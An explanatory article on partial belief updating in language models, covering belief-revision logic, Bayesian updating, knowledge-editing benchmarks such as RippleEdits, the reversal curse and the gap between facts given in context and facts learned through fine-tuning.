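# Partial belief updating in language models when new facts arrive in context

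## What a complete update would require

Partial belief updating is a failure in which a language model accepts a new fact and repeats it correctly when asked, but still gives other answers that the fact has made false or unlikely. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that stops at some date and leaves out most people's private lives, so users supply the missing facts themselves. How much this helps depends on how consistently the model applies the new fact in its other answers.

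Suppose an assistant manages Dana's calendar. According to an early message, Dana lives in Seattle. According to a later one, Dana has moved to Portland, Oregon, about three hours' drive south. When the user asks where Dana lives now, the assistant answers Portland. But when the user then asks for a plan for Monday's commute, the assistant schedules Dana to leave at 7:30 to beat the traffic on the Lake Washington bridges, which connect Seattle to its eastern suburbs.

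The news about Portland is a contextual fact, meaning a claim that reaches the model in its input, through a prompt, a document or an earlier turn of the conversation. Stored knowledge, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and holds in its numerical weights. Dana's old address came in a message, so it is contextual too, but the locations of Portland and Lake Washington are stored, and planning a sensible commute requires both kinds of information. The direct question is "Where does Dana live?", because its answer is the contextual fact itself. A consequence is a claim that must be true, or becomes more or less likely, if the contextual fact is true. For example, Dana certainly lives in Oregon now, and probably no longer drives across Lake Washington. The complement of a claim is its negation, here "Dana does not live in Portland".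 In a partial update, the model changes its answer to the direct question but does not change its answers about the consequences or the complement to match.

The message could have made the Seattle address out of date without mentioning it, as in "Dana's lease in Portland began in May." This is an implicit conflict. Researchers often supply conflicting facts on purpose. In-context editing means changing a model's answers about a fact by stating a new one in the prompt, while model editing usually means altering the weights.

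### Four ways to measure a model's belief

Researchers cannot directly look up what a model believes about Dana, so they have to infer it. The most obvious way is to ask the model, with or without a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Researchers can also use the probabilities that a language model computes at every step for each possible next fragment of text. For example, they can give it "Dana lives in" and check how much probability it assigns to "Portland". They can also look at the model's actions, such as the commute plan. Finally, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations.

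A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is 80% confident about the title of Beyoncé's latest album. It might assign probability 0.8 to the title, or probability 1 to a sentence that gives the title and adds "I am 80% sure". It is unclear whether a present-day assistant's confidence is reflected in its probabilities or its words, because later training on human ratings encourages models to express uncertainty in words, or to leave it out, and has made the raw probabilities less reliable on some benchmarks.

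Philosophers who work with degrees of belief have tended to give considerable weight to action. A toy principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* ties a credence, or degree of belief, to the price at which a person would accept a bet. By that measure, the assistant still believes Dana is in Seattle, whatever it says when asked directly. Philosophers dispute whether any of this amounts to belief in the human sense; "belief" here is shorthand for what the four measures detect.

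### The logical standard

The best-known theory of how a new fact should change a set of beliefs is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who gave it its classic form in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K, and Cn(K) is everything that follows logically from K. If p is the new fact, K+p is the result of adding p and everything that then follows, without removing anything. K∗p is the result of revising K, which means adding p and removing whatever has to go. The following conditions on revision matter most for Dana.

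- Closure: K∗p = Cn(K∗p). Whatever follows from the revised beliefs is among them.
- Success: p ∈ K∗p. The new fact is among the revised beliefs.
- Consistency: if p is consistent, so is K∗p.
- Minimal change: K∗p ⊆ K+p, and if ¬p ∉ K then K∗p = K+p. Revision brings in nothing beyond p and what p implies together with the old beliefs, and where p contradicts none of them it throws nothing out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) splits minimal change into two postulates, Inclusion and Vacuity. It also adds Extensionality, which requires that two logically equivalent ways of stating the move lead to the same beliefs. A direct question tests only Success. An assistant that accepts that Portland is in Oregon and answers "Portland", but then denies that Dana lives in Oregon, breaks Closure. An assistant that keeps both addresses while accepting that nobody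 lives in two cities breaks Consistency.

The standard construction removes the old address in two steps, K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p, where ÷ is contraction. Contraction, called retraction in work on language models, withdraws a sentence without asserting that it is false. The agent first withdraws "Dana does not live in Portland", then adds the new fact. But the withdrawn sentence follows from "Dana lives in Seattle" and "nobody lives in two cities", so the agent must also withdraw one of those. Logic alone does not determine which. Gärdenfors proposed a ranking, called epistemic entrenchment, on which an agent keeps general laws over single facts because the laws explain more, so here it would withdraw "Dana lives in Seattle".

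The AGM postulates for revision are weaker than the phrase "minimal change" suggests. An agent can satisfy them and still discard every old belief that p does not imply, as long as p contradicted something in K. On learning of Dana's move, such an agent would lose its beliefs about Dana's job title and the capital of France. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, make the same complaint: the postulates do not seem to require an agent to keep old beliefs in exactly the cases where the new fact conflicts with them. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, observe that everyone in the field wants minimal changes but that approaches differ on what makes a change minimal. Anyone testing whether an update disrupts a model's unrelated beliefs therefore has to decide which of its earlier answers had nothing to do with the move.

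AGM assumes, as Freund and Lehmann point out, that the agent's knowledge changes while the world stays the same, but Dana's move is a change in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that there is a book on the table should conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who learns that a person has just put a book there should not. Theorists call the first case "revision" and the second "updating", a distinction that work on language models mostly ignores. One remedy is to attach a time to each sentence. "Dana lived in Seattle last March" is still true after the move, but should be withdrawn if a message explains that the Seattle address was a typing error all along. An attempt at a complete update can therefore change too much, as when an assistant concludes from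 the move that Dana never lived in Seattle.

Logic gives less guidance about the commute, because living in Portland makes driving over Lake Washington very unlikely but does not contradict it. Even when two beliefs are more strictly connected, giving up one may not lead an agent to give up the other, depending on how the agent holds them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob holds the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Bob changes his mind about Smith and Abe does not. An assistant that stores "Dana crosses Lake Washington on the way to work" as a separate item is in Abe's position, and the AGM postulates do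 not require it to drop the item.

### The probability standard

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Degrees of belief bring the commute back in, and they come with two rules that a researcher can check with arithmetic. One is that the probabilities of a claim and its complement add up to 1:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

The other governs change. In the simplest Bayesian account, new evidence goes to probability 1 and everything else adjusts. A message from a user rarely deserves that much trust (the sender may have misheard, or may mean another Dana). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a more flexible rule for evidence that raises a probability without making it certain. Write P for the probabilities before the message and P′ for those after it:

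P′(B) = P(B|A) P′(A) + P(B|not A) P′(not A)

P(B|A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. Let A be "Dana lives in Portland" and B be "Dana's commute crosses Lake Washington". Say that P(B|A) is 0.01 and P(B|not A) is 0.6, and that the message lifts the probability of A from 0.05 to 0.95. Then B should go from

P(B) = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.5705

to

P′(B) = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0395

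A model might report 0.95 for A after the message, 0.40 for not A, and 0.50 for B. Its answer to the direct question is exactly right, but its probabilities for A and not A add up to 1.35. If it bet on them, it would pay $95 for a ticket worth $100 if Dana lives in Portland and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if she doesn't. Only one ticket can pay out, so the model would lose $35 wherever Dana lives. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book and treat a willingness to accept it as a sign that the credences are at fault. The probability of B has also fallen by only 0.0705, about 13% of the required 0.531. The three reports imply different probabilities that Dana lives in Portland, with 0.95 from the report for A, 0.60 from the report for not A, and about 0.17 from the report for B.

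This model lacks coherence. A set of answers or probabilities is coherent if it agrees with logic and the rules of probability, whether or not it is true. A model that ignored the message and kept 0.05, 0.95 and 0.5705 would be coherent but wrong about Dana.

Jeffrey's rule requires the two conditional probabilities to stay fixed while the probability of A changes. In *Decision*, Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity, after machine rods that transmit motion without bending. The assumption holds only under normal conditions. If the message had added that Dana kept the old job and still drives in from a friend's place in Seattle most mornings, 0.01 would no longer be the right value for P(B|A), and a model that left B near 0.5 might be updating correctly. A fair test therefore needs the model's own conditional probabilities both before and after the message. Hase and colleagues make the broader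 point that two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so it is hard to call a surprising answer irrational without knowing what else the model believes.

To control how facts were connected, researchers generated sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties more likely given others. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture would probably, though not certainly, be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences, fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, and gave both the same new facts. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. The researchers added the new facts by changing the language model's weights, so the experiment provides no evidence about facts that arrive in context. It does show that,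 in an artificial world, it is possible to measure exactly how far an update falls short.

### Why no finite reasoner meets the standard

Closure requires an infinite amount of work. "Dana lives in Portland" implies that Dana lives in Portland or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*, and any other sentence could replace the one about Dickens. An agent who believed everything that followed from its beliefs would be logically omniscient, which no person or machine is. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought closure was misguided even as an aspiration. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes the principle from his 1986 book *Change in View* that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", and explains his reason, which is that mental resources are limited and should not be used on beliefs that are of no use to anyone. Hase and colleagues raise a similar worry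 about models that act in the world. Keeping beliefs in order takes time away from the task, and people sensibly stop thinking about a confusing observation well before they have worked out everything it implies.

Two replies preserve much of the standard. Isaac Levi read the closed set K as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, a larger set than those it actually believes, so closure describes what the agent is accountable for. Harman's own complaint was about explicit beliefs; he allowed that large numbers of implicit beliefs produce no clutter by themselves (Harman 1984). It would be unreasonable to penalize a model for never having derived the sentence about Dickens, but it should work out the commute, because the user's request makes that consequence nontrivial.

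The point where a reasoner stops updating may follow a pattern. In *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, Ellis and Spiegler (2026) model a person who passes news along a web of causes and effects but may stop after a fixed number of links. Everything beyond that point keeps its old probability. Suppose a chain runs from Dana's home to her route to work, then her departure time, then her availability for an 8:30 call. If she moves, a reasoner who updates only one link away will change the route but not the departure time or her availability. On a simple chain, the model predicts that a reasoner who is right about a distant link is also right about the nearer ones. The reasoner may also find it harder to infer anything from a conclusion than from an observed fact. In one of the paper's examples, a bidder at an auction who sees a rival's bid judges its meaning correctly, but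 a bidder who has to reason about a hypothetical bid does not. Ellis and Spiegler were modeling people, and whether language models fail in the same order needs to be tested.

### Refusal and forgetting

A Seattle commute plan does not by itself prove a partial update, because the assistant may never have accepted the news that Dana has moved. Rott once described the Success postulate, which requires an agent to accept new input, as "beyond controversy", but Friedman and Halpern criticized it. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster sees a heavy book and a light one land together, and will probably not abandon the theory after one trial. Later theories let the agent reject the input. In credibility-limited revision, K stays unchanged if p is not credible enough. Selective revision accepts only part of p, perhaps just that somebody claims Dana has moved. Rejecting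 the input can also be the right response. Hase and colleagues note that chatbots already reject some of the false claims that users press on them, and that developers may well want them to.

An assistant may also accept a new fact and then lose it, say, forty messages later. Bayesian theory has trouble with memory loss because, under its basic rule, a certainty always stays certain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill is certain one evening that he is having spaghetti for dinner, and a year later he has no idea what he ate. By ordinary judgment, Bill has not contradicted himself. To distinguish forgetting from other failures to update, a researcher has to ask the assistant about the fact directly, both just after the message and again at the moment of the task.

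| | Dana's city, just after the message | Dana's city, at the time of the task | Commute plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete update | Portland | Portland | Portland |
| Refusal | Seattle | Seattle | Seattle |
| Forgetting | Portland | Seattle | Seattle |
| Partial update | Portland | Portland | Seattle |

This test can miss selective revision, because an assistant may answer "Portland" merely to report what the message contained. The probability it assigns to the claim would reveal this, provided that the probability and the stated answer measure the same thing. The second direct question may also prevent the failure that the researcher was trying to observe, because it brings Portland back into the context just before the task.

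Researchers explain partial updates in three ways. The first is that the update is local to the stated fact, so a model told that Dana lives in Portland repeats "Portland" but changes little else. The second is that models can draw the consequences of a new fact but fail to find or use the fact when a task calls for it. The third is that a model has no single set of beliefs to update, so its answer about Dana's address and its plan for Dana's commute may never have had a common source.

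## The case that models update only the stated fact

On this view, a model given a new fact updates only its answer to the question that fact directly addresses. The message about Portland may have given the assistant only a new answer to "Where does Dana live?", which it could produce by copying a word from the prompt. A new commute plan would take more than copying, and nothing in how a language model generates text forces it to recheck its other answers when a fact changes. If so, the consequences a model gets right are mostly ones it can copy or would have got right anyway, and when it gets one wrong, it repeats the old answer.

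The view comes from research on model editing, where a model can recall a new fact far more reliably than it can reason from it. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, used AlphaEdit, a method that alters selected weights, to give the reasoning model Qwen3-32B new facts, such as a change of head of state in South Korea. Without a chain of thought, the edited model answered 96.5% of the direct questions correctly, but only 4.3% of the questions that used the new fact as a step toward another answer. It had answered all of those multi-step questions correctly with the old fact, so it knew the other steps.

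### The first measurements

Early work on model editing checked whether a new fact held when rephrased and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, also checked what the new fact entailed. They adjusted the weights of small models, with about 100 million parameters, until the models accepted a claim such as "A viper is a vertebrate", and then tested whether the models accepted that a viper has a brain. Nearly every edit succeeded, and the models then got the entailed claim right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the editing method. They had got 58.3% of these claims right before the edit, so even the best method closed only about two-fifths of the gap to 100%. After ten edits in a row, accuracy on entailed claims was 61% with the best method and about 50%, the level of chance, with the other two.

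The models' beliefs about related facts were often inconsistent even before editing. A model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that a viper is a vertebrate, but the unedited models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time. The edits also changed claims they should have left alone. Hase and colleagues drew "belief graphs" by flipping each of a model's answers in turn and recording which others changed. In the data set with the viper example, which held 8,642 claims, the most disruptive 5% of flips each turned at least 2,752 correct answers into wrong ones, and the researchers could see no reason why one claim was connected to another. So these edits were local only in the sense that they failed to change many of the related claims that should have changed.

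### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, gave the problem its usual name, ripple effects, and a broader test, RippleEdits. They write a fact as a triplet (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces or adds an object, o\*. The ripple effect of the edit is the other triplets the model must add, change or delete to match. In their running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits uses six criteria to test whether the model has made the related changes correctly.

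- Logical generalization: facts that follow from the logic of the relation should change. Being a sibling is symmetric, so Carminowe's sibling is Prince.
- Compositionality I: if (o\*, r′, z) holds, the model should chain the edit to it. The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's profession.
- Compositionality II: if (e′, r′, e) holds, the model should reach the edit from e′. The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe.
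- Subject aliasing: the edit should hold under other names. Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling.
- Preservation: a new object should not push out the old ones. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: facts about the subject that do not depend on the edit should stay. Prince's mother is who she was.

The edits came from Wikidata. One subset holds 2,000 facts that Wikidata's editors added or changed during a 250-day window after July 2022, too late for the models of the time to have learned them. The other two subsets hold 1,000 false facts each. The researchers made these by replacing the object of a true triplet with the object of another triplet that had the same relation, so France's capital might become London, or Bill Gates's spouse might become Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. They chose the subjects at random for one false subset and from Wikipedia's most viewed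 pages for the other. They wrote sentence templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, such as which family ties change when someone's mother changes. A program then generated about 19 to 27 questions per edit, all within two links of the edited fact.

Some of these rules require one answer where logic allows several. In the running example, Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same, but one of the rules that Cohen and colleagues describe gives a person the mother of any newly added sibling, which would make Prince the son of Carminowe's mother. Both answers are consistent with the edit, as is a third, that the two are half-brothers with different mothers. A model could therefore give a sensible answer and be marked wrong, though it is unclear how often this happened.

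Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and they scored a follow-up question only if the model had shown before the edit that it knew the relevant facts. For example, they checked that a model could name a woman's children before they edited it to say she was someone else's mother and asked who that person's siblings were. This removes most cases of refusal and ignorance, which makes RippleEdits a fairly clean test for partial updates. However, it also means that each model and method is tested on a different set of questions.

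### Facts in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared the three weight-editing methods in their study with in-context editing. The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across models and subsets. In-context editing did better, by an average of 29 points for LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The best overall scores came from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which could be edited only in context because its weights were not accessible.

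| GPT-3, edited in context (% correct) | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Compositionality I | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Average | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

The averages overstate how well the model updates related facts, because a system that learned only the new fact would still pass the last three criteria. Preservation and relation specificity test whether other answers stay the same, and subject aliasing tests only the stated fact under another name for its subject. Without these three criteria, GPT-3's averages fall to 74.9, 80.7 and 60.9.

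Compositionality II also favors a model with the fact in its prompt, since the right answer is the name in the prompt. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that 31.9% of the follow-up questions in their RippleEdits test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could get them right by copying, and they scored those questions separately. When they trained a small Llama model further on each new fact, its accuracy on questions about consequences rose from 11.6% to 76.0% where the answer could be copied but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% where it could not, as one would expect from a purely local update. Putting the fact in the prompt raised accuracy on the uncopyable answers to 22.4%. That is still low, but Liu and colleagues did not screen out questions about obscure people the model knew nothing about.

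Putting a new fact in the prompt still worked better than editing it into the weights when both were tested on the same questions. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), a system that retrieved the fact into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.438 on RippleEdits, while the weight editors scored 0.14 to 0.17. Newer weight editors still score low on logical generalization. On edits to popular subjects, AlphaEdit scored 0.21 and the method introduced in *SUIT* (2025) scored 0.26.

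For facts in context, the local view rests mainly on the top row of the table. When the new fact was recent, GPT-3 could chain it to another fact nearly every time, but it got only a third of the logical consequences right. Its score was also far lower for popular subjects than for random ones. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in weight editing, where ROME, a method that rewrites single associations, scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones in the model GPT-J. They suggest the gap arises because popular subjects have more facts attached to them, so an edit leaves more to revise. One would expect such a gap if the model updated only the stated fact.

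### What the wrong answers were

If models updated only the stated fact, most of their wrong answers should be the old ones. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each combination of model and method, and found few old answers among the in-context failures of the two larger models.

| Failures after an edit | Old answer | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, in context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
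| GPT-NeoX, in context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, in context | 11% | 71% | 18% |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

An abstention here is an answer such as "unknown" or "a mystery". It means that the new fact led the model to drop its old answer to the neighboring question, but the model did not replace it. In AGM's terms, the model contracted without expanding. This failure is milder than the one the local view predicts, because an assistant that says it no longer knows how Dana gets to work is more useful than one that says she crosses Lake Washington.

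The 10% and 11% figures probably underestimate how often models keep the old answer. The 200 failures came from the whole benchmark, including questions about preservation and relation specificity. The old answer is correct on those questions, so a failure there can never count as a return to it. If half of LLaMA's sampled failures came from such questions, the old answer would account for 22% of the rest, which is still a minority.

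Abstention may also explain why GPT-3 did so badly on logical generalization. On popular subjects it scored 31.0%, while the much smaller LLaMA scored 57.2%, which is odd if the score measures reasoning ability. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%. If GPT-3 abstained equally often on recent facts, it was right about two-thirds of the time when it answered. Its 33.3% score on recent facts therefore reflects both wrong inferences and abstentions, and the abstentions may result partly from how the researchers worded the prompt.

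### "Imagine that"

Cohen and colleagues began every in-context edit in their study with "Imagine that", as in "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince." They chose the phrase because false edits can contradict what a model has stored, but they also used it for the recent facts, which were true.

Supposing something is different from learning it. If a user writes "Imagine that Dana had moved to Portland", the assistant should not change Monday's plan, but it should still assume Dana lives in Portland when asked about the imagined Dana's commute. "Imagine that" therefore doesn't excuse a wrong answer to a question about the imagined situation. The phrase does make it less clear how much of the real world carries over, and "a mystery" is a fairly natural way to continue a story in which a pop star has just acquired an unexplained brother.

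The phrase probably lowered some scores. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) found that models read hypothetical passages less accurately than other passages, and that stored knowledge interfered more, even when the models were told to rely on the passage alone. But the phrase could also have raised scores, because a model that would reject a false statement may accept it as a supposition. Determining which effect was larger would require a version of the test that states the facts plainly.

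Stating a fact plainly in the prompt does not guarantee that the model believes it, either. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B without asking it to imagine anything. They then asked about causal implications and for numerical estimates several steps removed from the fact, and set tasks such as debugging code whose correct fix depended on it. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They also translated the model's internal activations into words, and found that terms like "false" and "wrong" surfaced more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. The false facts did affect other answers, which counts against the view that models update only the stated fact. But the model seems to have registered these facts as untrue even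 while working out their consequences, so inferring a correct consequence is weak evidence that a model has accepted a fact.

Gao and colleagues noticed a similar wariness when they gave Qwen3-32B bare one-sentence facts. In one chain of thought, the model wrote that it had to use the user's fact "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge". Models they trained on news-style stories about the same facts used those facts much more reliably. RippleEdits consists entirely of bare sentences, many of them absurd, so it may understate how fully a model would update on an ordinary message about somebody's move.

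### Showing the model how to reason

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) offered an early reply to the local view in *RIPPLECOT*. They suspected that a prompt containing only the new fact fails because it does not show the model which chain of facts to follow. Their method, RippleCOT, puts five worked examples before the question, each with a new fact, a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. In one example, the new fact is that Richard Dawkins is the author of the novel *Misery*, and the question is the author's nationality. The reasoning goes from the book to Dawkins to the United Kingdom, which gives the answer "British".

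Adding worked examples sometimes had a very large effect. On MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps, the open model Vicuna-7B scored 20.6% with "Imagine that" alone and 87.3% with the worked examples. On the popular subset of RippleEdits, which Zhao and colleagues concentrated on, it rose from 82.0% to 89.8%. The examples mostly demonstrate a procedure, so the model must already have had much of the ability to draw the consequences of the new fact. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fact had changed only one answer.

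This evidence has weaknesses. By default, the examples for both benchmarks came from MQuAKE, so on that benchmark the model saw the type of question it was tested on, and it got credit if it answered any one of three phrasings correctly. Vicuna's RippleEdits score dropped from 82.0% to 43.2% when the researchers told it to think step by step without giving it examples. GPT-J improved from 26.1% to 47.5% with the worked examples but still scored slightly below two weight-editing methods. Stronger models did better with the plain instruction. On multi-step questions, GPT-4o scored 79.1% with "think step by step" and 87.9% with RippleCOT, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and 85.2%. Zhao and colleagues give only one RippleEdits figure per model, so their results don't show whether reasoning helped with logical generalization, where GPT-3 had done worst.

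All of these models have long been superseded, and most current ones write out their reasoning without being shown examples. Researchers have since tested GPT-5 on facts that conflict with its stored knowledge. They have also built two benchmarks, STALE and MEME, to check whether models apply an update to earlier statements and later actions, which RippleEdits does not cover. Gao and colleagues reran RippleCOT on Qwen3-32B and found it a strong alternative to retraining. It did even better when they put exactly the facts each question needed in the prompt, instead of having the system retrieve them from a store of updates. At least some of the remaining errors therefore came from failing to find the right fact or combine it with the examples, rather than from failing to infer what followed from it.

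## The case that models draw consequences from facts in context

On the opposing view, language models infer well from text in their context, and narrow updating results mainly from learning through weights. The edited Qwen3-32B that failed nearly all its multi-step questions had its new facts added by changing its weights. On this view, the assistant that plans a drive across Lake Washington could work out what living in Portland implies, but nothing in the request for a commute plan prompted it to use the message about Dana's move. If that message came directly before the request, the assistant should plan the route correctly.

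The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that compare giving a model facts in the prompt with giving it the same facts through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts.

### The reversal curse

These comparisons grew out of a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found in models trained on sentences of the form "A is B". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each fact. Given a description, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but 0.0% of the time if they had put the name first. In the name-first case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so the training had not helped it recall the fact in reverse.

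Facts from a model's original training show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a parent in 79% of queries about 1,000 real celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the names of those parents, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. But Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 easily reverses a fact in its prompt.

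The reversal curse has persisted in newer models. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, still scored near 0% on reversed facts after ordinary fine-tuning. Training it to fill in hidden words raised its score on the invented celebrities to 45.0%, but the score fell back to 0% if the celebrity's name was never hidden. Inside the model trained this way, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The model seems to have stored two separate facts rather than inferring one from the other.

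### The same facts in context and in weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, turned this contrast into a controlled comparison. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. The facts were invented, so the model could not have learned them earlier. They used four sets of data:

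- Comparisons: a hundred statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- Syllogisms: 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", each with six possible conclusions. Here the right one is "All troff are yomp".
- Celebrities: the invented people from the reversal curse experiments, with four names to choose from for each description.
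- A hierarchy: 2,200 short encyclopedia-style documents about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations came from the real world, but invented words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. If gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony.

The model did not see the possible answers. The answer to which it assigned the highest probability counted as its choice. The model therefore had to make any inference from the prompt without writing out a chain of thought.

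| Test | Score by guessing | Advantage of context over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | 25% | Very large: near ceiling against near zero |
| Comparisons, reversed | 50% | Noticeable |
| Syllogisms | 17% | Large |
| Hierarchy, reversals and syllogisms | 25% | Clear |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | 25% | Minimal |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than chance. After fine-tuning, the model always favored names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. Gemini scored about as well as chance before it was given any of the facts, so part of the gap comes from a bias that fine-tuning introduced.

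A further experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports the view more directly. They had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The model fine-tuned on this data did about as well as the model with the documents in its prompt, and in many cases better. So a model could derive the consequences while reading, which did not happen in ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could store them once they were written out.

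The pattern holds for ordinary news as well as invented words. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) presents 75 plausible news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters answered accurately with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters struggled even with the news in the prompt. Some of the questions are easy to answer by copying, though. After reading that Andres Patel has become the world's fastest man over 100 meters, a model only has to repeat his name when asked who holds that title.

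Park and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on questions and answers about the news taught the model almost nothing if the news itself came earlier in the same training conversation. They suggest that the news made the answers easy to predict, so training had little error to correct. If so, a model's ability to use a fact in context can keep it from learning that fact in its weights.

### Negation neglect

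The gap between reading a text in context and training on it is especially wide when the text carries a warning. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on documents that presented invented claims as true, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Several sentences before and after each document explained that the story was false. The researchers asked the model 50 questions, some of them indirect, about each of six claims and counted how often it answered as if the claim were true.

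| Condition | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Warned documents in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned on warned documents | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the same documents without warnings | 92.4% |

A person who reads "this story is false" above a story about Sheeran's medal concludes that Sheeran has no medal. The model mostly drew the same conclusion when the story was in context, though 15.3% is still well above 2.5%. In training, the warnings made almost no difference, even when they appeared before and after every sentence about the claim. The researchers call this effect negation neglect.

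The wording of the negation mattered a great deal. Documents that put it inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", left belief at 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. So fine-tuning can teach a negation in the same sentence as the claim, but it mostly fails to connect a claim with a separate sentence about it. In another experiment, the researchers added training examples in which the model denied a false claim about a volcanic eruption. The model learned to deny the claim while still training on the warned documents, but its belief quickly rose again when the researchers removed the added examples and continued training.

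### Why a weight update need not spread

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, offer a mathematical explanation. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. Let s(q) be the model's score for a claim q, such as the logarithm of its probability. Let g(q) be the gradient of that score, a list of numbers that records how sensitive the score is to each weight. A small change Δ to the weights then changes the score by approximately

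Δs(q) ≈ g(q) · Δ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The same Δ changes the score of every other claim through that claim's own gradient. Whether learning one claim moves another therefore depends on the angle between their gradients, and the result respects logic only if the gradients happen to line up in the right way.

Every small update moves the scores for a claim and its negation by equal amounts in opposite directions only if their gradients are exact opposites, g(not q) = −g(q), with a cosine of −1. Chang and colleagues measured a cosine of about +0.85 in the last layers of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. At that cosine, if the two gradients are equally long, a step along g(q) that raises the score for "Dana lives in Portland" by 0.10 also raises the score for "Dana does not live in Portland" by 0.085.

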